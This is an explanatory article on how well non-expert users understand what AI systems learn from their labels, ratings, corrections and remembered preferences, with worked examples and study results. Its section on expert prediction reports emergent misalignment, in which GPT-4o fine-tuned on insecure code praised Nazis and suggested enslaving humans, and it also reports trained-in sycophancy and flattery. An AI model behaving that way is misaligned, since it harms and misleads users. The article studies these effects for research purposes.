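# Whether non-expert users understand what a model learned from their feedback

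## Terms, and how researchers test what a user understands

Feedback is anything a user does that a system may learn from, including labels (marking a message as spam), ratings (scoring a song), corrections (telling a chat assistant that its answer was wrong), edits, instructions and ordinary conversation. Most people who give feedback are non-experts, meaning they have no training in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs acquire their behaviour from data. They see what they put in and what comes back, but they have to guess what changed in the system, if anything. Researchers in human-computer interaction have spent about two decades measuring how accurate those guesses are.

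A small case from 2023 shows the difficulty. Be My AI uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs to blind people, and takes follow-up questions by chat. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* (2024), an interview study with 26 blind and low-vision people, used the app to read the extension number of an office phone. The participant dialled the number to check it and reached the school counselor. The participant told the app that the number was wrong, and it replied with an apology. The participant likes to give such corrections "because then as a user I have the power to improve it."

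Perhaps so, but the apology is weak evidence. Another participant in the same study asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was really a white cane, and the app went on describing a hiking pole. Even if the phone correction had some effect, the model may only have stopped repeating one wrong number, which is a much smaller change than reading office phones better, for this user or for everyone. Generalization is what a system does in cases that the feedback did not cover, so a person who corrects one answer and expects the system to learn a rule is predicting how it will generalize.

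Some systems make that prediction easy to check. In interactive machine learning, a user repeatedly gives feedback and sees the changed system, in short cycles. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes the updates as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes at once, in one respect and by a small amount. It contrasts this with a project in which machine learning practitioners grouped proteins by structure, met with biochemists to hear what was wrong with the grouping, then adjusted the settings and brought a new version to the next meeting. Crayons, a system that Fails and Olsen introduced in 2003, let users work without a practitioner as intermediary. They brushed over parts of an image to mark foreground and background. After each round of strokes, the system redrew its division of the whole image, and users aimed their next strokes at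 the places it had got wrong.

The cycles also change the user. Music students who trained Wekinator, a program that turns gestures into sound, learned to give it cleaner examples, and some changed their goals to suit what it could do. An exchange with a chat assistant looks like one of these cycles, except that the user gets no redrawn image to check.

### Mental models

A user carries a mental model from one cycle to the next. The term, which human-computer interaction took from cognitive psychology, means a person's internal picture of how a system works, which the person uses to predict and steer it. A system's representation of its user is called a user model, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) distinguishes the two. A mental model can be very simple. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who thinks that a computer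 remembers typed text once somebody presses "save". That belief is enough for the novice to predict that switching the machine off before then loses the work. A good mental model also helps a user see a system's limits, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review. For feedback, those limits would include the point at which a correction stops having any effect.

An earlier study, *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), distinguishes functional mental models, which are knowledge of how to use a system, from structural ones, which are knowledge of how and why it works. For example, someone who knows that turning up a thermostat warms the room has a functional model. A structural model includes knowing that the dial sets a target temperature and that the heating runs at the same strength until the room reaches it, so a person who has one won't turn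 the dial to maximum to warm the room faster. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because knowing which button to press doesn't help much after pressing it has failed.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether people knew how to use an AI writing assistant and whether they knew how it worked. All 48 participants watched a video explaining that pressing Tab brings up as many as five suggestions. For half of them, the video also explained that a language model generates the suggestions from the text in the editor and that the software filters them before display. Participants then took a quiz with four questions about use and three about the inner workings. Those who had seen the longer video did better on the questions about the inner workings.

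Some beliefs about AI are neither functional nor structural. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that the field's methods also pick up analogies and human-like pictures of AI. For example, when Be My AI listed brands that a familiar bar did not sell, one user explained the error by speaking as the app: there is one tequila, so there must be another beside it, and since I can't tell which, I'll make one up. This is a loose description of the mechanism, but it would still lead a person to double-check brand names, which is sensible.

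Two more terms describe how good a mental model is. Soundness is how much of the model is true of the system, and completeness is how much of the system's workings it covers. Kulesza and colleagues borrowed both words from formal logic and explain them as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". Someone who believes only that the heating stops at the set temperature has a sound model of the thermostat, but an incomplete one if a timer also lowers the target at night. Someone who knows about the dial, the sensor and the timer, but thinks a higher setting makes the boiler burn hotter, has a more complete but less sound model.

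Explanations can also lack completeness or soundness. A music service's explanation is incomplete if it names only some of the listeners whose tastes shaped a recommendation, and unsound if it presents a set of rules when the service actually computes a weighted sum.

Scoring can blur the distinction between knowing little and believing a lot that is false. In the 2013 study, 17 people explained why a music recommender had picked each song. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones, then converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. One correct statement with no incorrect ones gives a difference of 1, the same as five correct statements with four incorrect ones.

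### Tests of understanding

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list the ways researchers try to elicit one, including interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting. Each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so results are hard to compare across studies.

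Scenario questions describe a goal or a situation and ask what the user should do. In the 2012 study, participants used an internet radio station that they could adjust by rating songs or telling it what to prefer and avoid. One question supposed that they wanted more music by artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. There were six such questions. To separate knowledge from guessing, Kulesza and colleagues also asked how many of the options a person could rule out before answering, and turned the reply into a confidence value. The comprehension score is

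score = c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + … + c₆k₆

where c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and k is the confidence, from 1 to 4. Totals run from −24, for somebody fully confident and always wrong, to +24, for somebody fully confident and always right. Four right answers at confidence 3 and two wrong answers at confidence 4 give 12 − 8 = 4. Had the same person been unsure about the two wrong answers, at confidence 1, the total would have been 12 − 2 = 10.

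So the score penalizes confident errors more heavily, which seems right for people who will act on what they believe. But it also mixes knowledge with boldness. A hesitant person with five right answers and one wrong, all at confidence 1, scores 4, the same as the bolder person who got only four right. With four options per question, blind guessing at confidence 1 averages −3, not zero. To address the mixing, Kulesza and colleagues repeated their comparison between groups without the confidence weights, and the result barely changed.

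Scenario questions cover only the situations that a researcher thought of, and multiple-choice questions let people recognise an answer they could not have produced. Confusing wording can also distort the results. In the writing assistant study, the group with the longer video did worse on a true-or-false item claiming that the assistant "does not rely on AI". Interviews afterwards showed that everybody knew it was an AI system, and Rismani and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the "not". A good quiz result also doesn't guarantee that people will use the system well. The same group accepted more of the suggestions in which the researchers had planted language errors, relative to the length of their letters. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample, which is too little evidence to conclude that knowledge does harm, but it does show that a quiz about a system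 doesn't measure skill in supervising it.

Prediction tests, also called forward simulation, show a person a new input and ask what the system will do with it. This is probably the most useful test for feedback, since a researcher can choose inputs that the feedback did not cover and so measure beliefs about generalization directly. *Micro-entries* (2020) identifies the main limitation, which is that someone may predict the output correctly without knowing why it will occur. The paper suggests adding confidence ratings and written reasons, and asking during the session as well as at the end. People can also score well without knowing anything about the system. If a spam filter sorts nine messages in ten correctly, a person who can recognise spam will correctly predict about nine in ten of its decisions. Asking people to predict the system's failures, a method included in *A Multidisciplinary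 Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), removes much of this advantage.

How well someone predicts a model's behavior can also depend on what they know about the task. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used a question-answering game to follow people's beliefs about translation errors over time. Fluent and intermediate speakers improved steadily, but people with only basic knowledge of the language struggled, perhaps because they couldn't recognize the errors.

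A researcher can also ask users to estimate how many of the next hundred cases the system will get right. Comparing the estimate with the measured accuracy shows whether a person expects too much or too little of the system, but not whether they know where the errors fall. Someone who correctly estimates that a text reader is 80% accurate may not know that it handles print well and handwriting badly. An estimate of accuracy also doesn't measure trust, because a person can think a system is usually right and still decline to rely on it.

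Interviews can reveal beliefs that a questionnaire would not have listed. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) asked people how chat assistants remember things. Some thought that memory lasted only within one conversation, others thought it was an extension of the model's training data, and many said they did not know. But an interview question can prompt people to form a theory on the spot, and people may use a system well without being able to explain it. Reading chat logs avoids prompting people, but the logs can be hard to interpret. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that a person who ends a conversation may have got the answer they wanted or may have given up.

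The easiest method is to ask people how well they understand the system, but their answers are the least reliable guide to what they know. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants received explanations of an AI's decisions that varied in correctness, then predicted further decisions. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, and prediction accuracy had fallen more steeply. The five self-rating questions correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but weakly with prediction accuracy (.24 at most).

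Self-ratings can also diverge from knowledge over time. In the 2012 radio study, people who didn't get the lesson on how the radio worked rated their understanding higher after five days, but their comprehension scores did not change significantly. Studies need to report self-rated and tested understanding separately because people decide how much more feedback to give, and whether to check the result, based on how well they think they understand. A single score that averages the two would hide the people who overestimate their understanding, who are the most likely to be surprised by what the model does.

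### What the model actually learned

All these tests compare a user's belief with the truth about the system, but there is more than one standard for what a model learned from feedback. One standard is a change in the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that chat assistants' parameters stay fixed during ordinary use. By that standard, the participant with the office phone taught the model nothing at the time, though the company could have trained a later model on the saved exchange.

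Another standard is changed behaviour. A model normally receives the earlier messages of a conversation again with each new one, so a correction can change the next answer without changing any parameters. By this standard, the participant may have been right for as long as that chat lasted. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so an answer that differs after a correction might have differed anyway. A fair test compares repeated answers with and without the feedback, in new cases as well as the corrected one.

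The last standard is whether the product stored something. Many assistants keep notes, profiles or past conversations outside the model and insert them into later chats. Lin advises asking where the information is stored, how long it stays there and who reuses it, instead of whether a model remembers someone.

In a system like Crayons, the choice of standard hardly mattered, because new brushstrokes retrained the model and updated the picture at the same time. With chat assistants, the same belief can meet one standard and fail another. For example, the people who thought an assistant's memory was part of its training data could correctly predict that it will recall a food allergy next week, and so pass a test based on predicting behaviour. But they would be wrong about where the allergy is stored, and so perhaps about whether deleting a note would remove it.

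## What each kind of feedback changes in the system

Moving an email to another folder can change a filter's parameters within a second. Asking a chat assistant for shorter answers usually changes only its input text, not its parameters. The table gives the usual case for five kinds of feedback, though details vary by product.

| Feedback | What the system computes | What changes | How soon | Scope |
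|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as moving an email to a folder | New word counts, or a training step on the labelled example | The model's parameters | Within seconds in a small interactive system | Usually one account or project |
| Weight on a word or feature | The user's number replaces or adjusts the learned one | One parameter, sometimes with side effects on others | Within seconds | Every case with that feature, in one account or project |
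| Choice between two answers | Scores from a reward model, then further training | The parameters of a shared model | At a later training run, if the company uses the choice | Everyone who uses the model |
| Standing instruction | Nothing in advance; the model reads the instruction with every message | Text in the prompt | At the next message | One conversation, project or account |
| Stored memory | A note, and later a decision about when to insert it | Text kept outside the model | Usually by the next conversation | One account |

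### Labels and weights

Naive Bayes, a method that many early spam filters used, is simple enough to work through by hand. The filter counts how often each word occurs in each folder and turns the counts into probabilities. For a new email, it multiplies together the evidence from the separate words. A word that had never occurred in a folder would get a probability of zero and rule that folder out, so the filter adds one to every count, a fix known as add-one smoothing:

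P(word | folder) = (occurrences of the word in the folder + 1) / (all words in the folder + size of the vocabulary)

Suppose the vocabulary has 20 words and the filter has learned from two folders, "work" and "family", with 10 words of email in each. "Meeting" occurs three times in "work" and never in "family". Its probability is (3 + 1)/(10 + 20) = 4/30 for "work" and 1/30 for "family", so it favours "work" 4 to 1. "Friday" occurs in neither folder, so it favours neither.

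An email arrives that reads "meeting Friday bring snacks". The other three words are all new to the filter, so "meeting" decides, and the email goes to "work". It is about a family gathering, and the user moves it to "family". That folder now holds 14 words, one of them "meeting":

- "meeting": 4/30 for "work" against 2/34 for "family", or about 2.3 to 1 for "work"
- "Friday": 1/30 for "work" against 2/34 for "family", or about 1.8 to 1 for "family"

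After the correction, the same email would go to "family" at about 2.4 to 1 (ignoring how many emails each folder holds), as the user wanted. But the user didn't mean that meetings have less to do with work, or that Fridays are for family. An email reading "Friday deadline" would have favored neither folder before the move, and now leans towards "family" at about 1.6 to 1. The label didn't include a reason, so the filter counted all four words as evidence for "family".

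The same action can seem to do nothing when the filter has more data. If each folder held 10,000 words and "Friday" had already occurred 100 times in both, moving the email would shift the odds for "Friday" by about 1%. A user who saw no difference might conclude that the filter had ignored the correction.

Some systems let users supply the reason directly, by telling the filter that "meeting" should count more towards "work". The change then applies to every email with that word, without further examples. Its side effects depend on how the filter stores the request. If the filter adds five occurrences of "meeting" to "work", the odds that "meeting" indicates "work" rise to about 4.4 to 1. However, "Friday" now favours "family" by about 2.1 to 1, up from 1.8, because "work" contains more words but still no "Friday". A filter that stores the user's weight as a separate multiplier avoids this,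 though the slider on the screen could look the same in both designs.

### Choices between answers

People who rate chat assistants often see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Companies pool these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

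P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the score of an answer, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Suppose a reward model scores each answer with a weighted sum of two features, whether it is correct and whether it is long, each coded as 1 or 0. In every pair the raters saw, they preferred a correct, long answer to a wrong, short one. Weights of (2, 0), which reward only correctness, and (0, 2), which reward only length, both score the preferred answer 2 points higher and so give each of the raters' choices a probability of 0.88. More pairs of this kind would not help distinguish between the two sets of weights.

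The different weights lead to different predictions for a pair the raters did not see, a correct short answer next to a wrong long one. Weights (2, 0) give the correct answer a 0.88 chance of being preferred, and weights (0, 2) give it 0.12. Weights (1, 1) fit the original choices equally well and give it 0.5. The raters may all have known that they were choosing for correctness, but the reward model receives only their choices, not their reasons. To convey that reason, a rater would need to see a pair in which the correct answer is shorter, and raters rarely choose which pairs they get.

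Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer method, trains the assistant directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. The score in the formula then measures how much more likely the assistant is to give an answer than it was before training. The ambiguity remains because the data are the same.

These choices also take effect later and affect more people than a label in an email program does. An expert comment in the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI* notes that OpenAI may later decide to train on recorded ChatGPT conversations. If it does, one person's choice is combined with everyone else's and the result reaches all users, as happened with the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew because it made GPT-4o too flattering.

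### Instructions and memories that spread too far

A plain-language instruction can include the reason for it, which a label or a choice cannot, but it often leaves unclear where it should stop applying. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied requests such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." When they put such a request in the prompt, the model tended to follow it in other contexts too, which they call overgeneralization. The prompt also has to accompany every later query, and as requests accumulate, it gets harder to work out which apply.

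Their remedy, C3PO, changes the model's parameters so that it follows a request only where the request applies. In one example, the request is to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. GPT-4 first writes questions that the request covers, such as how to write a basic queue class in Python, and similar questions that it doesn't cover, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. A general dataset supplies unrelated questions, such as ones about the Haitian revolution. The model answers all the questions as it normally would, then revises its answers to the covered questions to follow the request. DPO trains it to prefer the revised answers to the originals. At the same time, ordinary training on its original answers to the other questions keeps its behaviour on them steady.

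The researchers tried this with 100 requests, half of them written by GPT-4, on a small open model called Mistral-7B. They scored how much better the model followed a request where it applied (at most 1) and how much its behaviour shifted where it did not (ideally 0). Placing the request in the prompt gave scores of 0.68 and 0.50. Telling the model to reason first about whether the request applied halved the unwanted shift to 0.25, but also lowered the first score to 0.40. C3PO scored 0.56 and 0.15. DPO without examples of where a request does not apply did worst, at 0.33 and 0.52, so C3PO's results depended heavily on those examples, which users rarely supply. The second score also counts chance differences between two answers as a shift, so the gaps between methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

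Mistral-7B is weak by current standards, but assistants that remember their users have the same problem. A common design places the stored text before the conversation, so the model receives a remembered preference much as it would an instruction. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models profiles with preferences such as a humorous tone or a nickname, then asked for formal messages to people like tax agents and loan officers. The models applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences they should have left out. One wrote to an insurance agent as "Rambo", and another set out a legal dispute as a school newsletter. All ten could recall every preference when asked, so their failure was in deciding when to use them.

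In that study, models that applied more of the suitable preferences generally also applied more of the unsuitable ones, and switching on explicit reasoning raised both rates. Adding an instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences greatly reduced misuse in some cases, from 86% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 41% to 22% for GPT-5.2, with little loss of suitable use. For formal letters, then, much of the problem may depend on standing instructions that the company writes and the user never sees.

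Subtler situations are harder for models. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same remembered preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For example, the assistant remembers that a user will only drink pour-over coffee made from single-origin beans, and the user asks what to order at a market. The user has plenty of credit in one version and just enough for the self-serve urn in the other. Claude Opus 5 picked the sensible reply both times when given four to choose from. But when it wrote its own answer to the second version, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

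When the eight models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%. The figures were almost the same for pairs in which the model had chosen correctly from the four replies, so recognising the right answer did little to help a model write one. A stricter prompt also improved the choices more than the written answers. Lu and colleagues' scoring calls for some caution because it left out answers that offered one option for each situation, and a user might have been happy with those.

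More elaborate memory does not seem to solve this. In *OP-Bench* (2026), adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61% on a test of whether they avoid forced, repetitive or flattering use of what they remember. Systems that summarized the user's character or mapped relations between events tended to do worse than those that only looked up relevant passages. It is also unclear whether users want all of this personalization. Annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) preferred the answer that used memory in 39% of comparisons and the one without it in 42%. When the prompt pushed for heavier personalization, they preferred the answer without memory 49% of the time and the personalized one 35%.

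Models can also apply a preference too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models would carry a preference stated in one setting over to a related one, and they did worse there than on the original topic. Reminding models to take preferences into account closed the gap for several of them. So a user who mentions a preference once can expect models to sometimes apply it too broadly and sometimes too narrowly, and can't easily tell from its wording which will happen.

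### Reactions in ordinary use

People also give feedback unintentionally when they rephrase a question, complain, say thanks or leave. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to find such reactions in real conversations and sort them into categories such as repeating or rephrasing, pointing out a mistake with or without the correction, and asking for clarification. A second model classified 47.9% of the negative reactions as ones that should change the answer for every future user with the same question. A reply that a pasta recipe should be vegan, for example, is useful feedback, but only for the person who sent it. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the judgments in a sample of 165. By this estimate, about half of the negative reactions people type should not change a shared model, even if the person hoped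 to improve it for everyone.

Users' reactions do help a model correct the answer at hand. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two models to revise their answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. These figures are rough because the automatic scoring agreed only weakly with human checks. In a second experiment, the researchers planted errors in good answers, which made scoring far more reliable. The larger model succeeded in 96% of these cases with feedback and 86% without, and the smaller one in 78% and 43%.

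Even when a user's correction fixes a problem, a model judging the result can fail to prefer the fixed version. The researchers asked a strong model which revision was better in the real conversations where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. It picked the fixed one just 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller one's. Developers often use models as judges in this way, so a company testing whether user corrections help could wrongly conclude that they don't and stop using them.

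A system that learns from users' reactions over a longer period also has to interpret them. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a very small model shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score on new tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts with the help of the user's comments, its score peaked at about 52 around day 6, had fallen back to its starting level by day 14, and was 5 at the end of a full year.

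Kongsilp also built a separate program to score the simulated users' reactions, but its second version counted politeness as approval. In one case the model had bought nothing, and the user signed off with "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The program gave this the top score, so the model was trained on the failed attempt. In three of the five runs with this version, the model mostly stopped buying anything after training on one to three such attempts on the first night.

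The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. The model learns nothing from unclear reactions, such as silence or "I guess that'll do". "I said size 9" counts as a no, and "Great, now can you also…" as a weak yes. On recorded reactions, this check cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the program read as success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also missed more real approval. Four of five runs stayed close to the ideal judge for two weeks, at 53 to 60 points, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Nearly all of their lessons were correct, but there were only about two a day, compared with 20 for the ideal judge. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open, because earlier runs with even fewer lessons had held their gains for two weeks.

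A last experiment tested customer service agents with simulated customers who could not see the database that the agent was changing. The customers sincerely thanked the agent after failures, and the program classified their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures. With these lessons, the larger of the two models tested completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Even lessons chosen by whether the agent had actually succeeded lowered that model's overall score to 13%, possibly because most of them came from airline bookings, the easiest domain to succeed in.

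The models were tiny and programs simulated all the users, so the rates won't carry over to people and large assistants, but the mechanism might. Somebody who says thanks to end a conversation probably doesn't think of it as training, and users who can't check a result may sincerely approve of a mistake.

### Whether experts predict better

Even specialists seem unable to reliably predict what a model will learn from its training data, so users' wrong guesses may not come mainly from a lack of schooling. The best-known evidence is a 2025 finding by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model learned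 to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and suggested that humans should be enslaved. Such answers made up 20% of its replies to a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave them. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that before publication, the team also asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and that these researchers rated the real results "highly surprising". In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans similarly described a "little survey" in which people did not expect the outcome. Neither account gives the number of participants. A rating of surprise is also weaker evidence than a forecast with probabilities, and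 the team asked about this result because it had already surprised them. The survey shows that specialists can fail to expect a large effect, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

The control experiments suggest why reading the data was not enough. The broad misbehaviour mostly disappeared when the training data had the same answers but the users asked for insecure code for a security class. Evans suggests that the model fits a personality to the assistant in the examples, and that somebody who slips flaws into a beginner's code is more likely to be bad in general than only when writing Python. The examples fit more than one lesson, and the model learned one that nobody had intended, as happened with the reward model that could not distinguish correctness from length.

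Later work suggests that the effect is less regular than it first seemed, and no easier to predict. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping early often prevented it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that differences in answer length explained much of the apparent cure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that insecure code and bad advice lead to different kinds of misbehaviour, and that it is still unclear why the misbehaviour spreads so broadly.

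Training data meant to instil good traits can still make a model worse in some ways. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also raised their error rates and made them more sycophantic, meaning more willing to sacrifice accuracy to agree with or flatter the user. It also cites studies in which training on particular good traits improved behaviour broadly.

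*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can predict the effects of fine-tuning. Each of its more than 5,000 questions asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given fault, such as deception. Leading models that read a sample of the data did little better than chance, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model asked to forecast its own behaviour did worse than chance. The researchers' own system scored 0.80. It combined a careful audit of the data with how often each fault had appeared after earlier training runs and how prone the model was to it beforehand. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), simpler checks that scanned the training data for keywords and related meanings flagged none of the unintended behaviour that followed.

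Measuring earlier models works better than inspection. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, then measured the same behaviour in other fields. The rates differed widely between models and training settings. But on a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%, the rate in one field predicted the rate in another along nearly the same straight line. Predicting each model's rates from the other four models explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Models that learned to flatter people in one field, such as law, did so almost as often in others.

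Specialists can therefore predict some of what a model will learn, but mainly by training similar models and measuring how they behave. This requires access to the models, a set of test questions and a measure of the behaviour in the field the training covered. A user who has just corrected a chat assistant can, at most, ask it a few new questions and see whether its answers have changed.

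## How people picture a system while they train it

People who give a system feedback already have some idea of how the system will use it. They base this idea on how a person would learn, the first few things the system does, and whatever the screen shows. They can hold on to the idea despite a lot of evidence against it, and it affects which examples, rewards and corrections they give next.

### Theories about an office display

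In *How it Works* (2007), Tullio, Dey and colleagues followed eight office workers for six weeks as they got used to a new system. Screens outside their four managers' doors showed an estimate of how open each manager was to interruption, as a colour between red and green. Over three months, the software had prompted each manager once an hour to report how interruptible they were, and had learned to predict the replies from what the manager's computer could detect, such as typing, talking and the window in use. Its estimates agreed with the managers' own reports 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers then stopped the software from learning so that they could compare people's beliefs with a system that stayed the same.

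None of the eight participants knew anything about programming or machine learning. Before the screens were installed, they said they judged a manager's availability mainly by the door and by voices inside, and some said they also checked the online calendar. Later, the calendar was among the inputs they most often thought the software used, although it did not use anyone's schedule.

Their beliefs about the inputs did improve, but only because they named fewer wrong ones. They named about two correct inputs in both the first and last weeks, so their mental models became sounder but no more complete. Their reasons for dropping an input were not always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras, but only because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another ruled out sound because the colour hadn't changed after a conversation in the manager's office. That was a sensible test, but the software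 did use sound.

Each person's account of how the inputs became a colour hardly changed. Two people thought the software worked through a list of rules about things like whether the manager was on the phone and whether there were voices in the room. Two thought it recognised what the manager was doing and looked up how important that was. Three thought it compared the current level of activity with the manager's average, which was closest to the truth. The researchers suspect that these three were influenced by the display, since a continuous colour scale suggests a measured quantity.

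The eighth person still believed at the end that the manager set the colour by hand. Asked why the screen might show red when the manager was free, this participant suggested that the manager had finished her work but "hadn't hit the key". For half of the group, including this participant, the screen also listed up to three inputs behind the current estimate, such as "talking detected". The participant took this list as the manager's justification for the colour she had chosen.

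Such a theory survives easily because a forgetful manager can explain any wrong colour. Others protected their theories by adding to them, such as a special rule for calendar appointments or a "confused" state for a display that kept changing. They probably kept their theories because they had nothing to replace them with, rather than out of confidence, since several people said at the end that they had little faith in their own account. The list of inputs didn't show how the software combined them or what role the months of training played, and people had usually forgotten a newly learned input by the next week's interview. They also didn't discuss their theories much with each other, in some cases because they thought it would be cheating. Tullio and colleagues found no difference between those who saw the list and those who didn't, although with eight people only a very large difference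 would have shown up.

### What a short lesson taught and five days of use did not

These office workers could only watch the system, but the 2012 radio study by Kulesza and colleagues gave people one they could correct, and tested whether a lesson would help them do it. All 62 participants, only one of whom had any background in computer science, spent 15 minutes learning to use the radio. About half then spent another 15 minutes learning how it chose songs. They heard, for example, that the radio found similar artists by comparing the words used to describe them, and that those descriptions came from places such as music charts and Facebook pages. The method gives more weight to unusual words, and someone who knows this can work out that asking for "Merseybeat" will steer the radio better than asking for "oldies".

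Everyone then used the radio as they liked over five days, for at least two hours in total. The taught group did better on the comprehension test both straight after the lesson and on the fifth day, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. So the lesson raised people's tested understanding, but several days of rating songs and adjusting stations did not.

The untaught group's average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, while the taught group's fell from 5.6 to 5.3. By the fifth day, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the untaught listeners had convinced themselves that they were right. This may be easy to do with a radio, because a listener who asks for more energetic music will eventually hear an energetic song, whether or not the request had any effect.

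The evidence that understanding the radio helped people get better music from it is much weaker. Only the listener can judge a playlist, so the researchers asked people how satisfied they were and whether the result had been worth the effort of adjusting the radio. The taught group was not significantly more satisfied than the untaught one. People's final comprehension scores didn't predict their satisfaction either, and had little bearing on whether they thought the effort was worthwhile.

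People whose scores rose most between the first day and the last were more likely to say that the effort had paid off, but differences in improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in perceived payoff (R² = .07). The music itself may explain some of the rest, since the library held songs by only about 5,300 artists and some listeners complained about the selection. The link between improvement and satisfaction was about as weak (R² = .06) and narrowly missed statistical significance. The study made many such comparisons, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

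In the taught group, people who improved more had also adjusted or inspected the radio more often (a correlation of .39), but the untaught group showed no such relationship (.01). Kulesza and colleagues conclude that improving an already sound mental model helped people make better adjustments. Adjusting the radio could also have taught people something, but only if the lesson had given them enough background to interpret what happened.

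Of the 30 people who took the lesson, 22 became more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 who didn't take it. When choosing words to criticise the radio, those who took the lesson favoured "simplistic", while the others favoured "confusing" and "overwhelming".

However, people can learn how some systems work just by using them. Kulesza and colleagues cite a 2011 report by Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman that people learned the most important aspects of how gesture recognizers worked through repeated use. The difference probably lies in what users can observe. Someone training a gesture recognizer can repeat a movement with one small change and see at once whether the response changes. The radio played one song out of 36,000, which it might have played anyway, and the only further evidence was the next song.

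*Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021) found that the type of learning system also matters. In the study, 800 people taught a simple program the borders between three colours on a map. Each click gave the program the colour of one spot, and the program then redrew all its predicted borders. Each person taught 12 maps in a row, with eight clicks per map and no explanation of how the program learned. For half of the people, the program used nearest neighbours, a method in which every spot takes the colour of the closest click. For the others, it built a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a spot lies to the left of a certain line.

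On the first map, people who taught the nearest-neighbour program did no better than a computer clicking at random. They beat random clicking from the second map onwards and kept improving. People who taught the decision tree beat random clicking from the start but showed no clear improvement with practice. The session took about ten minutes, so a longer one might have helped them.

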